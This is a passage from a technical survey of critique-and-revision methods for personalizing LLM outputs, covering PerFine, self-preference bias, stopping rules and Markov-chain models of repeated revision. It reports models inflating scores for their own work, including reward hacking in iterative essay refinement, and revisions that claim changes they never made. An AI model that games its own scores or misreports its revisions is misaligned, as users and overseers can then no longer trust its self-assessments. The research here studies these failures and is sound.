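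The best evidence for the method as a whole comes from people judging stories written for them. Fourteen graduate students rated some stories, and then each compared four sets of new ones, without a long feedback session. They gave PREFINE's stories an average rank of 1.35 out of three, ahead of Self-Refine at 1.98 and the model with their history in its prompt at 2.67. The prompts kept revised plots to about the same length, so longer text is unlikely to explain the result. However, the students did not see the versions without a rubric, so we can't tell from their rankings which part of the method helped. Those who thought their rubric suited them also gave the stories higher scores, but some may have been generous with both ratings.

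### Whether a model favours its own text

A more basic objection is that a model may be too kind to its own work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this by comparing a model's scores for its own outputs with scores from a more reliable source. If ŝᵢ is the model's score for output i and sᵢ is the reliable one, then over n outputs:

bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)

A positive value means that the model overrates itself. The main test was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. The critic marked errors in each translation and deducted 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, down to a minimum of −25. The model then revised its translation, and the system kept the revision only if the model scored it higher. The researchers used BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one, in place of human scores.

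All six models overrated their translations, and the bias grew over ten rounds. For example, one Yoruba sentence described four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4's draft described four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation still described the rats as diabetic. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

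A graduate student scored 50 translations from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth. By this measure, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, with no measurable improvement in the translations. The text did become more fluent by another automatic measure. A user who can't read the original would see better English and couldn't tell that the meaning was wrong.

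The bias could have grown even if the models did not favour their own text, because keeping whichever version scores highest favours versions that the critic has overrated by chance. If ten equally good translations receive scores with independent random errors, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. When three open models each picked the best translation by their own scores, the bias was greater with 32 candidates than with one.

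In another experiment, which did not involve this kind of selection, they had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase translations by a different system. Quality fell, but the models rated the paraphrases as improvements, so their bias increased. This suggests that the models score their own style more highly. The evidence would be stronger if each model had also scored another model's paraphrases.

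*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises a related problem with earlier studies of models as judges. If a strong model always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's, its answers may in fact be better, but counting its choices would make it look biased.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, avoided this problem by using a program to decide what counts as an improvement. They used IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that software can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction and found, for each, a small edit that fixed the fault without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model separately accepted or rejected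 it in a new conversation.

Models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, and other models rejected 20.4% of them. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so the study found no sign that models defend their own drafts, though it could have missed a small effect. The comparison is also imperfect because some of the other models were much stricter than others. Models' objections to edits of their own drafts were sometimes sensible. One model rejected an edit that added a required name to its limerick because the edit broke the rhyme scheme.

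These were mid-tier models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) reports a similar result for a stronger model on a different task. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed earlier judgments for seven kinds of bias, and the prompt described each judgment as either Claude's own or another model's. The description changed Claude's accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. A general request to look for bias worked nearly as well as naming the type of bias, so a capable critic may need less specific guidance than the 2023 models did.

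Neither 2026 experiment contradicts the Yoruba translation example. Guey and Bougault gave the model a finished correction and asked whether to accept it, while GPT-4 had to find the error itself. A model can be willing to accept corrections and still fail to notice that a sentence about recovery has become one about illness. Their test also covered only simple, checkable instructions, and self-preference may be stronger on questions of style, which user preferences often involve.

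### Using a separate critic

The usual remedy for a biased critic is to use a different one. Xu and colleagues tried this with InstructScore, a model that marks the location, type and severity of translation errors but doesn't supply corrections. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved their translations over five rounds using its critiques. The score for GPT-4's translation of the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. But InstructScore could see the human translation, which no critic would have when a user asks a new question. The experiment shows that these models could make good use of an accurate critique, but it doesn't show that a separate model would supply one. A critic with similar training and no extra information may well overlook the same errors.

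A separate critic can also be a more capable model. Madaan and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B, a small open model, could write drafts but often failed to produce a critique in the required form or to revise when given one. When ChatGPT wrote both the critique and the revision, the share of mathematics problems solved rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. But ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the same kind of problem when it wrote the answers itself, so in this case the stronger model should have written the draft too.

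## How the draft is revised, and when to stop

After the critique, the model writes a new answer. In PRS, the prompt for this step contains the question x, the stated preference z, the draft y₀ and the critique f, so the revision y is a sample from π(y | x, z, y₀, f). The model writes the whole answer again from the first token instead of editing the draft in place. It has to copy any sentence that should stay the same, so a revision can change parts of the draft that the critique didn't cover.

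If there are several rounds, the developer also has to decide how much of the history to put in the prompt. Self-Refine includes all of it. PerFine, from *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (Maram, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), includes only the latest version and its critique. The drawback of a full history is that it gives the model more old text to copy. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on competition mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong. In mathematics, showing only the last solution worked slightly better. In programming, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved over successive rounds when it saw only its last solution, but not when it saw them all.

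### Whether models can act on a critique

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tested this with an instruction that leaves no room for taste. They generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words and told models to remove up to three particular ones. A revision counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly. These are the percentages of correct revisions:

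| Approximate model size (parameters) | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 175 billion | 38.5 | 35.6 |

Smaller models rarely succeeded, and even the largest failed more than 60% of the time. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did no better.

The researchers then tested summarization, a task that depends on preferences. They wrote feedback on summaries of 100 Reddit posts, had the largest InstructGPT model write 20 revisions of each summary, and used software to pick the revision most similar to the feedback. The chosen revision addressed at least one point of the feedback 72% of the time. Revisions written without the feedback did so only 15% of the time, so the model was using the feedback. Human evaluators preferred the chosen revisions to the original summaries in 67% of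 comparisons.

Newer models still fail to use some feedback on hard problems. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models only on questions with right answers. When a model got one wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the mistake. A filter masked the answer in that explanation. The model could try again up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts in the prompt. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback.

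Another model classified the errors that Claude 3.7 never corrected and attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to a failure to use clear, accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding any the model had already tried improved accuracy but did not close the gap.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) got a very different result. Its 1,000 problems include mathematics as well as essays in law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer must meet all of them to pass. When the researchers told the models which criteria they had failed, Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4% after four revisions. A small Llama model's rose from 1.4% to 30.1%.

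The feedback probably explains much of the difference. Lee and colleagues derived most of their checklists from reference answers, so a criterion can reveal part of what the answer should contain, while Jiang and colleagues tried to hide the answer. A model told where its proof went wrong still has to find a correct one. Most style requests leave much less to work out. A strong model should usually be able to follow requests like "cut the second paragraph" or "use a friendlier tone", although a request for sources is harder if the model can't look anything up.

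### How revisions go wrong

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives annotators four labels for an unsuccessful revision: it ignores the feedback, carries out only part of it, includes a claim of a change that wasn't made, or makes the change but breaks something else.

*Seq@K* (2026) documents some of these failures. DeepSeek and Qwen models were especially likely to resubmit a failed program unchanged. In another case, GPT-5.2 correctly refused a request, but the feedback said the refusal had to be based on the user's gender. Each revision reworded the refusal but still gave the user's netball team as the reason.

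Damage to good material is harder for a user to notice, because it may be in text that nobody asked to change. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that AI agents that research and write long reports disrupted existing content and citations when revising them. Tasks with right answers show how common such damage can be. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), which tested question answering with retrieved documents, revision repaired 9.3% of drafts and corrupted 3.1%. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), models diagnosed and repaired formal specifications, which describe a problem in exact logical terms. The models broke 11.8% of the correct specifications and broke more than they fixed. When a rule-based program made the diagnosis instead, the share of correct specifications broken fell to 1.3%.

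Whether revision is worthwhile therefore depends on how good the drafts are. Suppose a share g of drafts already suit the user, revision spoils a share b of those, and it fixes a share r of the rest. The share of suitable answers then changes by:

(1 − g) × r − g × b

If revision fixes 30% of bad drafts and spoils 10% of good ones, it helps on average only when fewer than 75% of the drafts were good to begin with. Taking the preference into account in the first draft raises the share of good drafts, so revision has fewer bad drafts to fix and more good ones it could spoil.

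Revisions also tend to get longer. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the answer becomes wordier with each round when nothing checks whether the changes help. When a critique lists omissions, the easiest way to address it is to add text, as in Ye and Ng's timeline example.

### PerFine

PerFine uses critique and revision to write a review as a particular user would have written it, given a star rating and a description of a business, book or product. The user doesn't state a preference, so the system retrieves up to four of the user's past reviews, which show their style, and up to four reviews of the same item by other people, which show what is worth mentioning. One model, the generator, writes the drafts and revisions, and another acts as critic. Both receive the retrieved reviews.

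The critic comments on tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and relevance to the topic. It has to base the first three on the user's own reviews and the last on other people's. Unlike the critic in PRS, it can reply that a criterion needs no further improvement. The revision prompt repeats the original instructions and adds the latest review and the critique, which it describes as feedback from an expert. It also tells the generator that the review has room for improvement, even if the critic found nothing to change.

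After each revision, the critic compares the new version with the previous one and keeps whichever sounds more like the user, a step called knockout. That version goes into the next round, and the process ends after five rounds.

Maram and colleagues tested PerFine on 2,500 users from each of three websites, with Llama-3.1-8B as generator and Qwen-2.5-14B as critic. Their main measure was G-Eval, in which a judge scores each generated review by its similarity to the one the user really wrote. These are the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

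| Method | Yelp | Goodreads | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.496 | 0.534 | 0.525 |
| Five rounds without knockout | 0.505 | 0.565 | 0.558 |
| Five rounds with knockout | 0.544 | 0.585 | 0.588 |
| Knockout, three revisions per round | 0.549 | 0.588 | 0.596 |

Over repeated runs, the version with knockout improved on the first draft by an average of 9.5% on Yelp, 8.8% on Goodreads and 11.6% on Amazon. These are relative gains, so the 9.5% on Yelp is a rise of about 0.05 on the scale.

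Much of the improvement comes from knockout, which rejects revisions that the critic considers worse and continues from the earlier version. Revision alone provides less than a fifth of the gain on Yelp and a little over half on the other two sites. The experiments lack a control in which the critic picks the best of several independent drafts, so they can't show whether selection without revision would have done as well.

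Larger critics produced better results. On Yelp, the score rose from 0.531 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen critic to 0.577 with a 32-billion-parameter one and 0.590 with GPT-5 mini. But the critic also picks the winner of each knockout, so the gain could come from better critiques, better choices between versions, or both. When the Llama model was its own critic, its scores were 4.5% to 6.9% above the first draft's, so self-feedback helped, though less than feedback from a stronger model.

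The choice of generator mattered more than revision in some cases. The first drafts of Ministral-3-3B, a smaller model, scored 0.550 on Yelp and 0.606 on Amazon, higher than the Llama model scored after five rounds with the Qwen-2.5-14B critic. Revision improved the scores of the three Ministral models by only 1.5% to 3.4%. A developer who can switch to a better model may gain more from that than from repeated revision.

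Scoring against a real review makes it harder for a method to do well just by producing longer or more polished text. But that review is only one of many the user might have written. When the judge instead compared the output with the user's past reviews, with GPT-5 mini as the critic, the gains were 3.0% to 8.5%. All of these scores come from models, and no users said whether the reviews sounded like them.

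### When to stop

A loop of T rounds needs 1 + 2T model calls, one for the draft and two per round for the critique and revision. Comparing each new version with the last, a step called knockout, raises this to 1 + 3T. With five rounds, that is 11 calls without knockout and 16 with it. On Yelp, adding knockout raised PerFine's token use per review from about 20,000 to 29,000, and the time from 2.3 seconds to 3.7. Writing three revisions per round took 39,000 tokens and 5.7 seconds, for a further gain of only 0.005.

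Later rounds of revision usually improve the output less. PerFine's scores levelled off after three to five rounds. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that in mathematics most of the gain came from the first revision, and scores levelled off by the second or third. On open-ended tasks scored by a judge, one 14-billion-parameter model's scores kept rising with more rounds, while smaller models' scores stayed flat or fell. The paper suggests that these tasks lack a clear error for the model to correct.

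The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds, as PerFine does. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) points out that this wastes computation on easy questions and may end too soon on hard ones. Maram and colleagues also list the fixed number of rounds as a limitation of their method.

Another option is to stop when the text stops changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that the changes between successive versions shrink roughly exponentially, but small adjustments never quite end, so software can stop once the change has stayed below a threshold for a few rounds. This needs no judge, but a model can settle on a bad answer, so *Semantic Early-Stopping* stops only when a quality score has also stopped improving. Some loops never settle. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own prompt, and about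 30% of the distinct words were new each time, even when there was no evidence that the previous prompt was faulty.

The critic can also decide when to stop. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that stops when the critique consists of the word "CONFIRMED", when the model reports enough confidence in its answer, or when it reaches a maximum number of generations. This works only if the critic can recognise a good answer. Models in RefineBench could choose when to stop revising and did so around the third or fourth turn on average, but even the best model passed only 31.3% of the problems.

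Refine-n-Judge instead has the same model critique an answer, revise it and judge whether the new version is better than the old one. The loop ends the first time the model doesn't prefer the revision, or after ten rounds. It ran for 3.4 rounds on average. Stopping at the first rejection saves model calls, but a single mistaken judgment can end the process early. After a rejection, PerFine's knockout keeps the old version and tries again.

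With GPT-4 as an outside judge, answers revised with a stopping check beat those revised without one 74% of the time. They also beat the best of ten independent answers, chosen by the model that wrote them, 98.4% of the time. Revision took three calls per round, so it needed about as many calls as the best-of-ten method. But a win rate of 98.4% on ordinary questions seems too high to reflect quality alone. Revisions tend to be longer, and Cayir and colleagues note that judges often favour longer answers.

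In principle, the loop should continue only while the expected improvement is worth the cost. If q(yₜ) is the quality of version t and c is the cost of another round in the same units, a simple version of this rule is to continue while:

E[q(yₜ₊₁) − q(yₜ)] > c

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) derives conditions under which a threshold of this kind is the best policy, and reports lower costs for the quality achieved on a coding benchmark. Running a program against tests measures q fairly directly, but for a stated preference only the user knows q, and any score the software uses is an estimate. In a chat, the easiest check may be to show the user the draft and let them decide whether to revise it again.

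Predicting when revision will help is difficult even where there are right answers. *Return or Revise?* trained a model to decide whether to revise each draft. The model chose to revise at least 94% of the drafts that revision would repair, but also 38% to 46% of those that revision would spoil.

### Diverging scores under repeated revision

Several of these rules rely on a model's judgment of its own revisions, and that judgment can become less reliable as the loop continues. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. They repeated this five times. 23 human annotators also scored the essays using the same rubric. Three annotators rated each version, and none saw two versions of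 the same essay.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators' scores and stayed high, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises the score it is optimising without improving what the score is meant to measure. The term usually refers to training, but here no model's weights changed.

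The two sets of scores rose together only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. For depth, detail and style, human ratings stopped improving after the first revision or later declined. These three qualities, which have no right answer, are closer to what a user might have preferences about.

The inflated scores seem to depend on the judge seeing the earlier versions and feedback. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score each essay separately, without that history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. They suggest that the author and judge make the same mistakes because they are the same model, but if the scores were inflated only because the model missed flaws in its own writing, it should have overrated the essays in this test too. Perhaps a judge that has requested changes is biased toward rating the next version as better.

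The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A practical precaution is to have the judge score each version in a new conversation. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, since with GPT-4 the scores diverged less and the human ratings were rising by the later rounds.

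Other evidence is less direct. The translation experiments by Xu and colleagues showed a similar divergence, but they relied mainly on an automatic measure of quality. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal* compared answers revised with and without feedback from real users. A judge preferred revisions that used the feedback to answers written in a single pass, by 51.0% to 37.6%. But it preferred revisions made without the feedback to those made with it, by 57.3% to 28.9%. A judge may rate a general attempt to improve an answer more highly than the particular change a user requested.

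### Models that reason before answering

Developers have trained many recent models to write out long reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, a model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again, so it may already have revised its answer before the user sees a first draft. It is therefore unclear whether a separate revision still improves the answer.

RefineBench asked 34 models to improve their answers without telling them what was wrong. Over five turns, the share of problems passed changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Reasoning models generally did a little better than comparable ordinary ones. GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to 29.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5% to 31.3%. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.1% to 7.9%, and its reasoning became 70% shorter after the first turn. It mostly checked that its previous answer was consistent instead of looking for a different one.

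These figures combine essays with mathematics, and results varied by subject. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. The checklists also list what a good answer should contain rather than what a particular user prefers.

The models had trouble identifying what to change. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete checklist, its final score rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. In another test, they gave models only half of the criteria, and the models met those but made little progress on the others. A stated preference also supplies criteria, so a model that has one is in a better position than a model told only to improve its answer. But it is unlikely to satisfy preferences the user leaves out.

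Gu and colleagues examined why reasoning models gain so little from seeing their earlier solutions. In mathematics and programming, answers drawn independently and then combined did better than the same number of answers written in sequence. Prompt length was not the main cause, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code did not reduce accuracy. The method of picking a final answer was not the main cause either, since the gap remained when both approaches used the same one.

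The models did explore less when shown their previous solutions. They reasoned much less and sometimes repeated a solution word for word. In programming, successive solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average similarity of 0.966 on a scale where 1 means identical in direction, compared with 0.877 for independent ones. In mathematics, the plain instruction "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems and fix them. When the researchers supplied errors from the full set of tests for each program, sequential revision caught up with independent sampling for two of the three models. This feedback contained information that the models could not have produced themselves.

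All of these tasks had right answers. Staying close to the previous answer is a serious fault when that answer is wrong, but it can be useful when a user likes a draft and wants only a friendlier opening. Not all models show the same weakness, either. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that repeated revision kept correcting wrong answers to reasoning problems and spoiled few correct ones. The models were small and mostly general-purpose, and an explicit critique was especially useful for the weaker ones.

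In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied revision guided by principles closer to user preferences, such as being friendly or using accessible language. They trained five models to write a draft, a critique and a revision in a single generation, with the principles listed in the prompt. The models could also keep the draft unchanged. On principles absent from training, a judge preferred the trained models' answers in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with the original models, which were given separate prompts for critique and revision.

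Part of this advantage came from revising more often. The trained models revised over 90% of their drafts, while the separately prompted ones revised between 21% and 99%, depending on the model. When both revised, the trained models' win rate ranged from 55.0% to 82.9%, and for two of the five the difference could have been due to chance.

The single generation used about 40% fewer tokens in total, because the model didn't have to read the draft and critique again in new prompts. But it wrote 1.8 times as many tokens, and these usually cost more than tokens the model reads. The final answers were twice as long on average. The trained model kept its advantage when Bell and colleagues considered only cases where its answer was shorter, so length does not fully explain the advantage. People preferred the trained models' answers in 85.3% of comparisons with the two prompted baselines, close to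 the judge's 91.3%. The researchers did not test whether another, separately prompted revision would improve these answers.

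## The probability model of drafting, critique and revision

The models that Bell and colleagues trained write the draft, critique and revision in one generation, while PRS uses a separate prompt for each. Either way, the model samples three texts in order, and each depends on the texts before it. Ye and Ng describe this with an equation for the probability that the model's final answer to question x is y:

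p(y | x) = Σ p(z) × π(y₀ | x, z) × π(f | x, z, y₀) × π(y | x, z, y₀, f)

The sum runs over every possible stated preference z, draft y₀ and critique f.

### The equation, factor by factor

The first factor, p(z), is the share of users who have preference z. The second is the probability that the model writes draft y₀ when its prompt contains the question and that preference. The third is the probability that it then writes critique f, and the fourth is the probability that it writes revision y given the question, preference, draft and critique. The product of the four factors is the probability of one complete sequence of preference, draft, critique and revision.

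Different paths can end in the same answer, so the equation adds up their probabilities. In the timeline example, the model started from a draft with no references and a critique asking for some. It could have reached the same text from a draft that already listed references and a critique asking for a heading above them.

The equation comes from the chain rule of probability, which also lies behind the product over tokens. The probability of several events together is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. For the four texts here, this gives:

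p(z, y₀, f, y | x) = p(z | x) × p(y₀ | x, z) × p(f | x, z, y₀) × p(y | x, z, y₀, f)

Summing over z, y₀ and f leaves p(y | x). The last three factors are the policy's own probabilities, because the model writes each text from a prompt containing exactly what that factor conditions on. These steps are exact. Ye and Ng's version differs only in the first factor, which is p(z) instead of p(z | x). This assumes that users' preferences do not depend on what they ask.

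The sum over all possible drafts and critiques has too many terms to calculate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible critiques of 100 tokens. Sampling an answer is easy, however. The software generates a draft, a critique of that draft and a revision, then discards the draft and critique. Over many runs, each answer appears as often as the sum implies, but the software cannot calculate the probability of the answer it produces.

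Simpler methods use fewer factors. Preference-conditioned sampling stops after the draft, and revision without a critique leaves out f. Dohan, Xu and colleagues described programs of this general kind in 2022 and called them "language model cascades". In a cascade, the random variables are pieces of text and language models supply the probabilities that connect them, so standard methods of statistical inference apply.

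### When the preference depends on the question

Constitutional AI meets the independence assumption exactly, because the software picks a principle at random regardless of the question. PRS does not, because GPT-3.5 generated each preference for a particular question. Making the preferences more general probably weakened this dependence, but it remains strong for summaries, where the keywords depend on the article.

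An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 80% of users want short answers, but only 40% of those who ask for a tutorial do. The model writes a short answer 90% of the time when the user wants one and 10% of the time when the user wants detail. With p(z), the probability of a short answer to a request for a tutorial is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With p(z | x), it is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

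Putting p(z | x) back into the equation removes the error and changes nothing else. PRS in effect samples from the corrected equation when it generates training data, because its preferences came from the questions. The approximation in Ye and Ng's equation therefore does not affect the data.

For a single user who has stated a preference, the first factor disappears altogether:

p(y | x, z) = Σ π(y₀ | x, z) × π(f | x, z, y₀) × π(y | x, z, y₀, f)

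The sum now runs only over drafts and critiques. Dividing the joint probability of y and z by the probability of z gives p(y | x, z) and cancels the first factor. The number of other people who share the preference therefore does not affect the answer, unless the model is worse at following rare preferences. The average over z matters only to a developer producing answers for many users at once.

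### A worked example with numbers

If we sort drafts into good ones, which satisfy the preference, and bad ones, which don't, the sum is small enough to work out by hand. The numbers here are invented. A draft is good with probability 0.4. The critic flags a problem in 70% of bad drafts and, wrongly, in 30% of good ones. The reviser repairs 80% of flagged bad drafts and 10% of unflagged ones. It spoils 20% of flagged good drafts and no unflagged ones.

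| Draft | Critique | Probability of this pair | Chance that the revision is good | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Flags a problem | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.096 |
| Good | Flags nothing | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 1.0 | 0.280 |
| Bad | Flags a problem | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.336 |
| Bad | Flags nothing | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.018 |

The products add up to 0.73, so one round of revision raises the chance of a good answer from 40% to 73%. Two numbers are enough to summarise the critic and reviser together: the repair probability, a = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, and the spoiling probability, b = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

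If a perfect selector keeps the better of the draft and the revision, the chance of a good output rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.59 = 0.754. The system could instead use its three model calls to write three independent drafts. At least one of them is good with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, but the user benefits only if a selector can identify it.

| Procedure | Model calls | Finished answers | Chance of a good result |
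|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Two drafts, perfect selector | 2 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Draft, critique and revision | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Draft, critique and revision, perfect selector | 3 | 2 | 0.754 |
| Three drafts, random choice | 3 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Three drafts, perfect selector | 3 | 3 | 0.784 |

With perfect selection, revision does better than sampling when both produce the same number of finished answers, but worse when both make the same number of model calls. Ye and Ng compared PRS with preference-conditioned sampling at equal numbers of answers. The numbers of calls were also close, because PRS uses one critique for many revisions.

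Independent drafts also depend much more on the selector. Three drafts include both good and bad ones 72% of the time, and the selector would have to choose a good one in 92.5% of those cases to match the 0.73 that revision achieves without a selector. That accuracy is hard to reach when the preference is a matter of taste. The small judge in Ueda and Takayanagi's story experiment agreed with people on only 63% of pairs.

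In this example, a critic that always asks for changes, as the prompt in PRS encourages, can do better than a selective one. If the critic flagged every draft and the reviser's success rates stayed the same, the result would be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the selective critic. The selective critic does better only when more than 60% of drafts are good. But the success rates would probably change, because a critic forced to criticize a draft whose real fault it can't detect is likely to criticize the wrong thing.

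### The break-even point

If a share g of drafts are good, revision raises that share only when the repairs outnumber the losses:

(1 − g)a > gb, which means g < a/(a + b)

With a = 0.59 and b = 0.06, the break-even point is 0.59/0.65, or about 0.91. Revision helps on average if fewer than 91% of drafts are good and does harm if more are.

Revision can make a model that is usually right less accurate, even if it rarely spoils a good draft. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes this as a base-rate effect and considers it especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. Suppose 95% of drafts are good, and revision repairs 30% of the bad ones and spoils 2% of the good ones. The repair rate is 15 times the spoiling rate, but revision repairs only 1.5% of all drafts and spoils 1.9%.

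Selecting a draft before revising it has the same effect as starting with a better model. If the system in the worked example drew five drafts and a perfect selector kept the best, that draft would be good 92% of the time. This is past the break-even point, so revising the draft would reduce the figure to 91%. A system that revises a selected draft should therefore keep the original as a candidate for the final answer.

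To apply the rule, a developer needs to know a and b, which requires someone to check answers before and after revision. Checking is simple for a word limit and much harder for humour. The two rates may also differ between preferences, so rates measured on requests for brevity would be a poor guide to requests for a gentler tone. The rule also counts every change equally, although a user may mind a ruined answer more than a draft left slightly too formal.

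### Repeated revision as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. If an answer is either good or bad, and a and b stay the same in every round, repeated revision is a Markov chain with two states. The share of good answers after each round follows from the share before it:

gₜ₊₁ = (1 − b)gₜ + a(1 − gₜ)

In the worked example, the share goes from 0.40 to 0.73, 0.85, 0.89 and 0.90, and it approaches 0.91. This limit is the break-even point a/(a + b). Below that point revision raises the share and above it revision lowers the share, so the process settles there wherever it starts. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − a − b, which is 0.35 here:

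gₜ = g* − (1 − a − b)ᵗ (g* − g₀), where g* = a/(a + b)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They call a the critique score and 1 − b the confidence level, terms they took from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). They measured the starting accuracy and both rates from a single round, then used these to predict accuracy in later rounds. In each round the model saw only its previous answer, as the formula requires, and the prompt asked the question again. The predicted curves were close to the measured ones over five rounds.

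This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The researchers estimated the rates from the first round, so only the later rounds tested the theory, and accuracy often changes little in those. They judged the fit by plotting the curves together. Most of the datasets contained questions with right answers, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. IFEval, which uses checkable instructions, was the closest to user preferences.

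In another test, Yang and colleagues set a Llama model's starting accuracy at values from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy always ended at the same level. This supports modeling each question as a chain, but it can't establish that all questions share the same two rates. If each question had its own rates, its accuracy would still settle at its own limit wherever it started, so the average accuracy would also settle at a fixed level.

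*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) gives each problem its own probabilities of improving and getting worse. The paper points out that individual checks need not be accurate as long as the model has some chance of improving its answer. That alone does not ensure a good result, however. If revision repairs a bad answer 1% of the time and spoils a good one 5% of the time, the chain settles at only 17% good answers.

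#### Why the limit is often too optimistic

Using one average repair rate for many questions can badly overstate the benefit of more rounds. The average weights each question by its chance of still being wrong, so it falls as revision fixes the easy questions and the hard ones make up more of what remains.

In an extreme version of the worked example, the model always repairs 354 of the 600 bad drafts and never repairs the other 246, because it misunderstands the preference in the same way every time. The average repair rate is still 0.59. After one round, 376 of the 400 good drafts are still good and the model has repaired 354 bad ones, so 730 of the 1,000 answers are good, the same 73% as before.

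In the second round, however, there are 270 bad answers and the model can repair only the 24 it spoiled in the first, so the repair rate drops from 59% to 9%. The share of good answers falls to 71% and stays there, while the formula predicts a rise to 91%. Even a checker that prevented all spoiling could not raise the share above 75.4%, although the share would eventually reach 100% with such a checker if the repair rate stayed constant.

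Real models can get stuck in a similar way. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model corrected about 20% of its errors and stopped improving after the first round. If it had kept correcting 20% of the remaining errors each round without spoiling any correct answers, it would have corrected 49% by the third. GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third round and reached 68% and 61%. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer errors that are harder to correct. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, while a larger share of DeepSeek's errors came from how it set up the problem. Three models are too few to establish a general rule.

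Yang and colleagues found that both rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds for Llama3-8B, so the extreme case isn't typical of every model. Tasks that depend on user preferences may be closer to that case than tasks that depend on general knowledge. For example, a model that considers 500 words concise will probably approve its own 500-word draft every time it critiques it.

*Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates to audit any step that takes one answer and returns another. It reports that Liu and Meng independently used these rates in a two-state chain. The paper studies whether the rates predict results on new tasks, how they depend on the step and its inputs, and what happens when different steps follow one another. Because the repair rate can drop between rounds, a developer running several rounds should remeasure both rates after each one.

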